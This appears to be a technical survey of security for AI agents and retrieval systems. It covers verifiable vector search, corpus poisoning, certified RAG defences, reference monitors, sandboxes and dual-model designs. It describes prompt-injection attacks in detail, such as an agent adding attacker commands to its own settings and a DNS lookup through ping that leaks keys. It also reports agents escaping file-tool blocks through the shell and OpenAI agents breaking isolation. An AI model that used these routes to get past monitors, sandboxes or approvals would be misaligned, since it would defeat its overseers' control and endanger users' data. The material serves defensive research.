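The search service stores an embedding vector for each passage and looks for the vectors closest to the question's. Comparing the question with millions of passages is slow, so most large services search approximately. A common method, HNSW, links each passage to similar ones. The search starts at a fixed passage, follows links to passages closer to the question, and keeps a short list of the closest found so far. A dishonest provider could stop the search early to save money, skip a passage it dislikes, or use an old index.

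Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, point out that HNSW has no short witness that would let a customer confirm the result without repeating the search. A check therefore has to cover every step of the search. In the simplest version, the provider sends the vector and links of every passage it visited, with Merkle proofs, and the customer's software repeats the search. The software rejects the result if the search needs a passage that the provider did not send. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) credits Pang and Mouratidis with an earlier Merkle-tree method for keyword search.

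Repeating the search requires a lot of data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, measured 77.6 megabytes for one query on about a million vectors of 3,072 numbers each. Their system, VIDA, avoids sending the vectors. It relies on the fact that the squared distance between a passage x and a question q is

|x|² + |q|² − 2(x·q).

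The document owner puts each vector's length |x| in the Merkle tree, along with a commitment, a short value that fixes the vector. The provider then has to prove only the product x·q. One proof covers the products for all the visited passages by combining them with random weights. As in Freivalds' check, a single false product would almost certainly make the combination wrong.

In a test that returned 400 passages, VIDA took 0.52 seconds per query, compared with 1.5 seconds for an older method that sends the vectors. Both used compressed vectors to rule out distant passages. But the owner has to build an index in advance, and this took more than five times as long for VIDA.

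VIDA shows the customer which passages the search visited and how they are linked. Atlas instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the index beyond the search result. The provider first publishes a commitment to its index, then proves that each result came from running HNSW on it. On a 96-core server, Avramov and colleagues measured these costs per query:

| Collection | Numbers per vector | Time to create the proof | Proof size | Time to verify |
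|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million vectors | 128 | 0.80 seconds | 16.5 kB | 0.04 seconds |
| 100 million vectors | 128 | 1.98 seconds | 16.5 kB | 0.07 seconds |
| 1 million vectors | 960 | 36.7 seconds | 75.5 kB | 1.94 seconds |

The size of the collection has little effect on proving time, but longer vectors take longer to prove, and text embeddings are often long. In a complete RAG system, a proof took 13.3 seconds. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' quality score by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. Even 4.3 seconds is slow for a chatbot, though it may be acceptable for a legal or medical search.

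Earlier systems were slower in Avramov and colleagues' comparisons. With the same search settings and one processor thread, zkRAG took 51.5 seconds and Atlas took 18.6. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) took 29.2 seconds at a setting that found the closest vector only half the time. It saves work by creating a proof only when a customer challenges a result. Customers can challenge any result that matters, but an agent that acts before the proof arrives may already have done harm.

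A provider can also avoid these proofs by running the search in a TEE, which the customer then has to trust.

### What a correct search can miss

Atlas proves that a result is correct for the committed index, but not that the index is well built. A provider could build an index in which no link leads to a particular passage. Every search would then miss that passage, but every proof would still be valid. VIDA has the document owner build the index and assumes the owner is honest.

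Approximate searches miss some close matches even when the provider runs them honestly. At the settings in the table, Atlas found the closest vector for just over 90% of queries. To prove that an exact search is complete, the provider must show that no omitted item is closer to the question than the last one returned, as *Efficient Authentication of Outsourced String Similarity Search* (2016) describes for text strings. Zhou and colleagues consider such proofs too resource-intensive for long vectors.

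A small collection needs neither an outside provider nor a complicated index, because a short program can replace both. If the shop has 10,000 passages, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers, its own software can compare a question with all of them in about 10 million multiplications, which takes milliseconds.

Even an exact search finds only the closest vectors, which may not belong to the most relevant passages. Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel can still be sent to a different address. The closest passages might explain how to change the address on an account, while the rule for parcels already in transit ranks eleventh in a search that returns ten. The embedding model and the number of passages returned therefore affect which information reaches the assistant. The shop must also compute the question's vector itself, because the proofs don't cover how that vector was computed.

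### Corpus poisoning

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds false documents to the collection. This is easy if the assistant searches the web, a public wiki or customer reviews. The false document passes all the checks described so far, because nobody altered it and a correct search returned it.

The standard example is PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then writes passages that are similar enough to the question for the search to return them and that lead the model to give that answer.

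Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested the attack on 100 questions from HotpotQA, using a search that returned five passages. Without an attack, the wrong answer appeared in 17 replies. One planted passage per question raised that to 60, and five raised it to 96. A model with about nine times as many parameters did hardly any better (57 and 95). A single planted passage was enough on its own in 57 of the 60 cases, and in all 96 of the cases with five planted passages.

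These counts include replies that mention the wrong answer only to reject it. An AI judge classified 35 of the replies from the one-passage test as endorsing the wrong answer and 9 as unclear.

Some simple defences failed. One detector looked for unusual gaps between the passages' similarity scores. It caught 59 of the 60 replies when there was one planted passage but none of the 96 when there were five, presumably because five similar passages leave no gap. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

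TrustRAG, which filters out clusters of similar passages and prompts the model to resolve conflicts, lowered the number to 11. Its effect on ordinary questions is unknown because the judge could not grade 147 of 200 answers as correct or incorrect.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The model answers the question from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers, so a hostile passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

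For multiple-choice questions, the system can get an answer from each passage separately and pick the most common one. Suppose a customer asks how long delivery takes, and the search returns ten passages, two of them hostile. Of the eight genuine passages, five lead to "three days", two to "five days" and one to no answer. The attacker does best by adding both hostile votes to "five days", but "three days" still wins by 5 to 4. If the genuine votes had been 5 to 3, the attacker could have forced a tie. The winner among the genuine passages is therefore safe if its lead is larger than the number of hostile passages.

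The operator sees ten votes and doesn't know which are hostile. If the lead is more than two, the winner is also ahead among the genuine passages, because removing two votes cannot erase that lead. Guaranteeing the same winner as before the attack requires a lead of more than four, because each hostile passage also pushed a genuine one off the list and so can change the lead by two votes.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "three days" and "it takes 3 days" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, keeps the keywords that reach a threshold, and asks the model to answer from those alone. Suppose the threshold is three answers and one passage is hostile. The attacker can then decide only whether to include keywords that appear in exactly two genuine answers, since those in three or more are always kept and those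 in fewer than two are always dropped. To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every combination of the keywords the attacker controls and confirm that the reply is always correct.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B with one hostile passage in ten. "Certified" means the answer is provably correct whatever that passage contains. Each row covers 100 questions.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
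|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

RobustRAG's best short-answer result was with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, where accuracy was 71% and 38% of answers were certified. An uncertified answer may still withstand an attack. In tests with real attacks, the model gave the attacker's answer at most 15% of the time, and up to 100% of the time without RobustRAG. The certified share falls as the number of hostile passages rises, and reaches zero when five of the ten passages are hostile. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

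Voting also works only if several genuine passages contain the answer. If only one document states the shop's rule on redirecting parcels, a single hostile passage can tie the vote.

### Later certified defences

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to lose less information. The model again answers from each passage separately, and a second model marks pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, favoring higher-ranked passages in a tie, and writes the final answer from the full text of those passages. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it scored 76% on RealtimeQA and 80 out of 100 for writing biographies, compared with 71% and 61 for RobustRAG.

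Its guarantee is weaker because it depends on how often the second model makes mistakes. The proof requires that at most a fifth of the passages are hostile, and that the second model wrongly finds contradictions between genuine answers at a rate below 1/(2m), where m is the number of genuine passages. With eight genuine passages, the limit is about 6%, and it falls as m grows. The second model classified 91% of sentence pairs correctly in a standard test and 70% in a deliberately difficult one. These figures cover all kinds of errors, so they don't show whether the model meets the limit.

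In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead combine the passages' embeddings and prove a limit on how far hostile passages can move the result. The system examines every group of n passages, and more than half of these groups must contain no hostile passages. With two hostile passages in ten, pairs meet this condition (28 of 45 are free of hostile passages), but groups of three do not (56 of 120). They report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on the question set MS MARCO when a fifth of the retrieved passages are poisoned. However, the limit does not guarantee a correct answer, because changing one date may barely move an embedding.

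*RAGSentinel* (2026), another certified method, reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 38% to 3%, compared with 6% for RobustRAG.

### When hostile passages fill the list

These guarantees all assume that the attacker controls few of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues justify this for web search by saying that the search engine is trusted and that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. The assumption is much harder to justify for a collection that anybody can add documents to, because the attacker can write many passages that really are the closest matches, and proving that the search was correct does not keep them out.

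Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this case in *Divide and Doubt* (2026). They planted five passages per question, and the search returned five. The attackers had no access to the search system's scores or internals. Their own attack uses four passages that support the wrong answer in different writing styles and a fifth that casts doubt on the evidence for the right one. The variety is meant to get past defences that look for similar passages. The table gives the share of HotpotQA replies that contained the wrong answer but not the right one, averaged over three models.

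| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |
| RAGuard (filters unusual text) | 6% | 64% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |

These results are consistent with the certificates, which give no guarantee when most of the passages are hostile. TrustRAG did best, but it relies partly on what the model learned in training. Tan and colleagues note that such defences are weaker when the model has learned little about the subject, and a model's only information about one shop's delivery rules comes from the retrieved passages.

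An operator can try to enforce the assumption by allowing each author only one passage in the list. This requires signatures or accounts that show who wrote each document, and it works only if the attacker cannot easily create more identities. For the shop's own rules, it is simpler to search only documents that its staff have approved.

### Checking citations

Many assistants cite the passages they used. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations that fail because the source does not exist from those that fail because the source does not support the claim.

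A program can check exactly whether a cited document exists in the shop's own collection by looking up its identifier. For published literature, a failed lookup doesn't prove that a model invented the citation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) points out that some citations matched no known work even before language models existed, because of misprints and gaps in databases.

Asking a model whether a reference is valid cannot replace looking it up. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references and let them search online. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model scored 56%, but only by rejecting almost every reference, including 88% of the valid ones.

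It is harder to check whether a source supports a claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) lists ways legal citations fail, including wrong page numbers, misquotations and real cases that do not support the argument. A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, but deciding whether a passage supports a paraphrase takes judgment. People often get this wrong too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a manual review that found errors in about 25% of citations, roughly half of them major.

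Automatic support checks are therefore statistical. Even a perfect check would not stop corpus poisoning, because the planted passage is in the corpus and fully supports the false claim.

### Which parts can leave the TCB

The table applies to integrity.

| Part | Can it leave the TCB? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Yes | Readers verify each passage and know the current version |
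| Search service | Yes | Trusted code computes the question's vector and verifies every result |
| Embedding model and index builder | No | They determine which passages a correct search can find |
| Authors of documents | Only for some questions | Few retrieved passages are hostile, and the genuine answers have a large enough lead |
| Model that judges whether a source supports a claim | No, if the system relies on its verdict | Nothing checks the verdict |

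Many operators will verify documents but not searches, because search proofs are slow. Verifying documents stops a hostile search service from inventing passages, but the service can still choose which genuine ones to return. It could return only favourable reviews of a product, or a general delivery rule without the exception that applies. If each result contains ten documents chosen from 1,000, the choice can also leak up to 78 bits of a secret, because there are about 2⁷⁸ possible choices. Verifying the search removes this choice, but the service can still delay or withhold results.

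None of these checks hides the customer's question from the provider. In Atlas, the customer sends the question's vector to the provider unencrypted, and the zero-knowledge proof protects only the provider's index. Private search systems such as Tiptoe search over encrypted questions, but Avramov and colleagues note that these systems generally assume the server runs the search honestly. A customer who wants protection against both spying and wrong results has to combine the two kinds of system, trust a TEE, or run the search on their own machine.

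## Tool calls checked by a reference monitor

A hostile passage that makes an assistant give a wrong answer can also make it send a file or spend money, if it has the tools to do so. Most of the checks described so far examine data, such as documents, tokens or stored answers. A tool call is more definite to check because it specifies an action. The model only proposes the call. A reference monitor outside the model checks it against a policy, a set of rules about permitted actions, and either passes it to the tool or refuses it.

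The monitor can refuse a forbidden call whether it results from an injected instruction, a hostile model or an ordinary mistake. The model still influences everything the policy permits. If a shop's policy lets an agent email invoices to the accountant, a hijacked model can still send the accountant the wrong invoice.

### The dispute over the model's place in the TCB

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a central part of an agent's TCB. Training a model never to do something makes the action unlikely but does not rule it out. If a check built on a model blocks 99% of unauthorised actions, attackers can search for the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build provable defences on such a component.

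*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which shares several authors with that paper, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted, just as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The argument makes no assumption that the model is honest, resists manipulation or has no backdoor. The TCB then contains:

- the host's operating system
- the sandbox and other isolation mechanisms
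- the policy
- the reference monitor
- any labels that record where data came from, and the code that updates and enforces them
- any part of a tool that helps to enforce the policy.

Other tools and their outputs stay outside.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2025 paper mostly describes how people build agents, while the 2026 paper mostly describes how they should. Whether the model is in the TCB also depends on the property being enforced. A monitor can enforce "no customer records leave the shop's computers" whatever the model does. But the model is in the TCB for "the agent sends the invoice that the employee meant", because the monitor can't independently determine which invoice that was. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that using a language model to write the policy or judge the calls brings the model's unpredictability back into the TCB.

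### One call from proposal to execution

Suppose an employee asks an agent to email July's invoice to the accountant. The model proposes calling send_file with the path "invoices/july.pdf" and the accountant's address. If a gateway alters the call before it reaches the monitor, the monitor checks the altered version. Each of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor (that it is tamper-proof, runs on every access, and is small enough to analyse) can fail as the call moves through the system.

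The monitor first parses the call to find the operation, the file and the recipient, which it must interpret exactly as the tool will. If the path is "invoices/../keys.txt", a careless check would place the file in the invoices folder, but the operating system goes up one level and opens keys.txt outside it. Shell commands are harder to interpret, because a short command can start a long script. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing monitors for agents assume structured calls with known meanings. A monitor that tries to interpret every command soon becomes too complicated to analyse. Tether therefore separates the part that infers what a command will do from the policy engine, which its developers verified in Lean. A wrong inference can still lead the verified engine to a wrong decision.

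Next, the monitor looks up the rules for this kind of call. The monitor is not tamper-proof if the agent can change those rules. One of the eleven real attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* exploited this in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without approval. A hidden instruction could make the agent add the attacker's commands to the list, and they would then run on the developer's machine. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any edit.

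The monitor then decides whether the rules permit the call. Even a monitor that works perfectly can apply a bad rule, as another of the eleven attacks showed. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown websites, but it made an exception for ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Ping looks up that computer's name in the domain name system (DNS), and the lookup can reach a server controlled by the name's owner. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name ping would look up, so the lookup leaked them. The paper attributes this to excessive privileges and a lack of control over where information flows. It was arguably also a gap in mediation, since no check examined the lookup.

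Finally, the tool must send the same file the monitor approved, but another program could replace july.pdf after the check. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by storing each input, or a reference to a fixed version of it, before checking the call. If it can do neither, it refuses the call. The monitor also fails to cover every access if the agent can send the file another way, such as by uploading it with a shell command instead of send_file.

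### Tests of three coding agents

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran all three with GPT-6.1 Sol in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, which showed what the surrounding software would block regardless of what the model did.

| Anderson's requirement | Test | Result |
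|---|---|---|
| Runs on every access | Write a file outside the project folder, with approvals switched off | Gemini CLI's file tool refused, but a shell command succeeded in all three agents |
| Runs on every access | Contact an internal computer | The web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but shell commands reached it in all three |
| Tamper-proof | Edit the agent's own settings file, with approvals switched off | Succeeded in all three |
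| Tamper-proof | Add a forged message to a saved conversation, then resume it | All three loaded it as a message from the user |

The gap between tools matters even without an attacker. When the real model used Gemini CLI, it wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, and in four of them the file tool had already blocked the write.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a language model review each action. Li, Huang and colleagues simulated five kinds of failed reply from the model, including malformed text and dropped connections, and the reviewers' software blocked the action every time. The reviewers approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. Both reviewers read text that the agent controls, so an attacker could use that text to try to trick them into approving harmful actions. The researchers did not test this.

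These tests show that the gaps exist but give little evidence of how often attacks would succeed. Each test with the real model had only about five runs, and some of the worst results came from a mode where the user has turned off approvals. In its normal modes, Codex CLI uses a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that also covers shell commands.

Li, Huang and colleagues also examined rules written in the model's prompt, such as "stay in this folder". These rules meet none of Anderson's requirements, because the model may fail to follow them, hostile text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect.

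### Holding back effects with Kairos

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) move the monitor from individual tools to the boundary around the whole agent. The agent runs in a small virtual machine. Changes to the user's project folder and all network requests pass through a monitor on the host, whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote.

A monitor that checks tool calls often has to judge an action before its purpose is clear. Suppose a coding agent finds instructions in an online guide to install a "hook", a script that runs whenever the developer saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work, but allowing this one could leave a script in the project that steals a key.

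Kairos can therefore release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. The policy asks three questions:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data go to this destination?

If the answers to the last two questions are both yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision. A deferred file change goes into a copy of the folder that only the agent sees. A deferred request waits at the boundary while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, for example when it fetches a web page, the decision cannot be deferred.

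In the example, the agent installs the hook in its private copy and carries on. When it next saves a version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send the developer's private key to an attacker, but the policy blocks the request. An oracle, which can be a language model or a person, then reviews what happened and discards the hook, which was never in the real project.

Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement, meaning that nothing leaves the virtual machine without passing the monitor and nothing becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it. The guarantee holds even if the agent is completely hostile, but it relies on the monitor, the isolation layer and the host. It also relies on the model's provider, because Kairos lets traffic to the provider through. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation broke through the infrastructure meant to isolate them, so designers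 must expect attacks on the isolation layer.

Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects. The policy identifies trusted and sensitive values by matching text, so an agent could disguise a secret by encoding it. The oracle can also make mistakes, and the untrusted content it reads may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Hempel and colleagues therefore measured this part of the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 prompt-injection cases. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

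| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent (a language model writes rules for each task) | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL (splits the agent into two models) | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred effect | About the same as full Kairos | 42.7% |
| Kairos with a language model as the oracle | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The oracle roughly doubled the number of completed tasks without a measurable loss of security. In the harmless runs, the policy released 83% of effects without the oracle.

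Kairos did less well on two harder benchmarks. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. That attacker could see only whether an attempt had worked, so an attacker who knew the policy and the oracle would probably do better. On open-ended tasks, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was still holding back.

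These benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, with no real boundary to monitor, so they test Kairos's decisions but not its confinement. In real use, the monitor would check file operations and network requests instead of named tool calls, so it could apply fewer kinds of rule and would have to leave more decisions to the oracle.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. The real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request. In the benchmark, the oracle used 18% more tokens in harmless runs and 34% more under attack.

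### Malicious tools and misleading descriptions

A monitor that checks only tool calls cannot detect what a tool does once it starts. If an agent asks an outside tool to convert an invoice to another format, the call looks harmless. But *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool installed on the user's machine normally has the same access to files as the agent. While converting the invoice, the tool could also read the shop's saved passwords.

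Scanners are an unreliable way to screen tools before installation. Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on malicious tools they had built for the study. VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, missed nearly all of them. Rejecting a tool if any of the six scanners flagged it caught more, but still missed 85% of the standalone tools that secretly used the computer's graphics processor. This rule also rejected 51% to 82% of harmless code repositories, depending on category.

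Li, Wang and colleagues explain why some tools are impossible to vet in advance. An email tool, for example, may come with written instructions for the model. One version tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while another with identical code tells it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code must give both the same verdict. A reviewer who reads the instructions could catch this example, but an attacker may reword them to hide their meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore check each call just before it runs, against permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request.

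In tests on eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced the share of completed tasks by at most three percentage points. However, the tested version could restore some calls that one of its two checks had blocked, so the paper's strongest guarantee does not fully apply to it.

A tool's description can also do harm, because the model reads it when choosing which tools to use. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues describe a malicious tool that is described as preparing the input for a popular video-search tool. The agent calls it before every search, so it can collect people's queries or replace them. In automated tests, malicious tools inserted themselves alongside at least 75% of 66 real tools from the LangChain and Llama-Index collections. A monitor can restrict which data each tool receives, but a tool the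 policy permits can still return false information.

There is less evidence about how common such tools are. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no openly hostile instructions in tool descriptions. The scan looked for known patterns, so it would have missed disguised ones. In ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills" (packages of agent instructions and code), *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, counting copies separately.

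A tool that was safe when approved may also change later. Of the 8,900 MCP servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address. Among these, the median time to the first change was less than a day. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host while keeping its name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

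Version pinning deals with part of this problem. The user's software records a hash of the approved package and the name of the server's host, then asks for approval again if either changes. The registry does not keep versions of tool definitions, so the software should also hash the descriptions it receives. Pinning cannot detect new code on a remote server that keeps the same address and description.

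Sandboxing limits what a bad tool can do on the user's machine. An invoice converter, for example, might be able to read only the invoice and have no network access. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a tool's requests to the operating system while the tool runs. It can block a hidden attempt to read passwords and let the conversion continue. A fixed policy decides the common cases, and a language model decides the rest. The system stores the model's decisions and can extend a permission from one file to everything in the same folder. Reusing decisions saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on remembered checks, and one mistaken approval can expose the whole folder.

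A local sandbox cannot control what a remote tool does with the data it receives. The monitor can only limit what the agent sends.

### Writing a correct policy for each task

The main objection to reference monitors for agents is that somebody has to write the policy. A phone app's developer can list its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of jobs, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A policy that is too strict stops the agent from doing its job, and one that is too loose may permit another leak like the one through ping.

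In Kairos, the operator writes general rules about trusted sources and destinations, and the oracle judges the cases the rules do not settle. This requires less work for each task, but some decisions then depend on the oracle's judgment.

A language model can also write a policy for each request. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that does this using only the user's trusted prompt, so an injected document cannot influence the rules. The paper argues that people don't need to write or review the policies. It analyses each policy to see whether it would permit any attack by a completely hijacked agent. This is a stricter test than trying a list of known attacks, but it still depends on defining "attack" correctly.

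Results from ordinary access control suggest caution. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model translate 372 written rules into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the translations passed all the tests. Dividing the work into steps and checking each one raised this to 50.3%. Some failures were only matters of coding style, but others gave people too much access. For example, a rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule about every nurse. With a single prompt, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something were wrong, compared with 12.5% for the stepwise process. Both of these percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

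An organisation can instead translate its existing written policy once and reuse the result. *NOMOS* (2026) reports tests of this approach on AgentDojo with two models. On banking tasks, the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 44–47% to zero, but some injected payments still went to people the user had paid before, and the benchmark did not count them. On travel tasks, a hostile calendar entry got through because one translated rule was weaker than the clause it came from. In another case, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The written policy did not forbid this, so even a perfect translation would have allowed it.

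A proof that the engine applies the rules correctly cannot show that the rules are right. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system whose core, verified in Lean, can confirm that a person approved an action and that the agent has not reused the approval, but not whether the person should have approved it. The system also relies on unverified Python code to pass calls to the core, and on people to declare correctly where data comes from. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a policy can run correctly and still be incomplete, and recommends adding test cases from people who did not write the policy.

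*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that nobody can yet reliably prove that a formal policy matches what people meant. It argues that explicit rules are still worth having, because people can read them, analyse them and tighten them safely. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission never allows an action that was previously forbidden. For example, taking ping off the list of exceptions cannot open another leak, whereas retraining a model to avoid ping might change its behaviour elsewhere.

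The difficulty also depends on how varied the agent's work is. The shop's customer assistant has only a few jobs, so staff could write its policy by hand. The policy might let it read the logged-in customer's orders and change the address on a parcel that has not left the warehouse. An employee's general-purpose agent has no such short list, so its policy would have to allow more or depend on somebody's interpretation of each request.

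## Keeping untrusted data away from the planning model

A reference monitor limits what a hijacked model can do, but it does not prevent the hijacking. Another approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A planner reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data, but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the planner receives only the name of a variable that holds the summary. The planner can then have the software show the summary to the user without reading the text itself.

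If a model without tools reads the emails, an instruction hidden in one can take over only that model. Neither that model nor the email's author can add an action to the planner's list, so both are outside the TCB for that property. They can still influence the values those actions use.

### One task step by step

Willison later acknowledged that, in this design, hostile data can change what a tool receives even when the planner chooses the right tool. Google DeepMind's CaMeL addressed this flaw in 2025. It has the planner write a program and labels every value in that program with its origin.

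*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 pm.

1. The planner reads the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel's messages, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
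2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable, with a label that records where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else. The address inherits the messages' label.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a small function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

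Suppose an attacker writes in the channel that Bob has a new address and that the agent should also forward all invoices to it. The instruction to forward invoices has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the quarantined model may return the false address, and then only the policy can stop the message. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would block it. That policy would also block Bob's real address, which is also labeled untrusted, so the employee would have to supply it.

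CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker examines every path through them. In this example, it would reject the program and show the planner the offending path so that the planner can write a better program. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as "any incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed", which CaMeL's call-by-call policies cannot naturally express. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

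### Counting what typed values let through

Some tasks require the planner to have information from untrusted data. For example, a coding agent cannot repair a reported bug if its planner receives nothing from the report. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model send the planner four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a fixed list. For a bug report, these might be the file, the line number and the kind of bug.

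As with any component that chooses among N acceptable outputs, a value can carry up to log₂ N bits.

| Value | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight kinds of bug | 8 | 3 |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 64-bit decimal number | At most 2⁶⁴ | 64 |
| Whole number of up to 100 digits | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |

The last row has room for 41 characters of text at eight bits each. A planner would have to decode the number before it could follow an instruction hidden in it, but developers can rule this out by limiting the number's range. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for the same reason.

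One of their test agents shops online and has to consider customer reviews, which anybody can write. The quarantined model turns each review into two numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product (0 to 10) and one for how relevant it is. If relevance is also scored from 0 to 10, a review passes on at most log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits. Prompt injection never succeeded against this agent or two others, which handled scheduling and bug fixing.

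An attacker can still post twenty fake positive reviews, or trick the quarantined model into giving every review a 10. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their threat model. A few bits can also do great harm, since a single yes or no may decide whether a payment is sent.

### Computer-use agents

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the actions' arguments or the values that determine which branch runs. Separating the models guarantees only control-flow integrity. In the example of Bob's address, this separation stops the agent from forwarding invoices but not from using the false address.

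The difference matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will close a window or confirm a payment. These agents also normally look at the screen before every action, but a quarantined design keeps the planner from seeing it.

Foerster and colleagues have the planner write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. At each step, the program calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. In a second call, a quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about that description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

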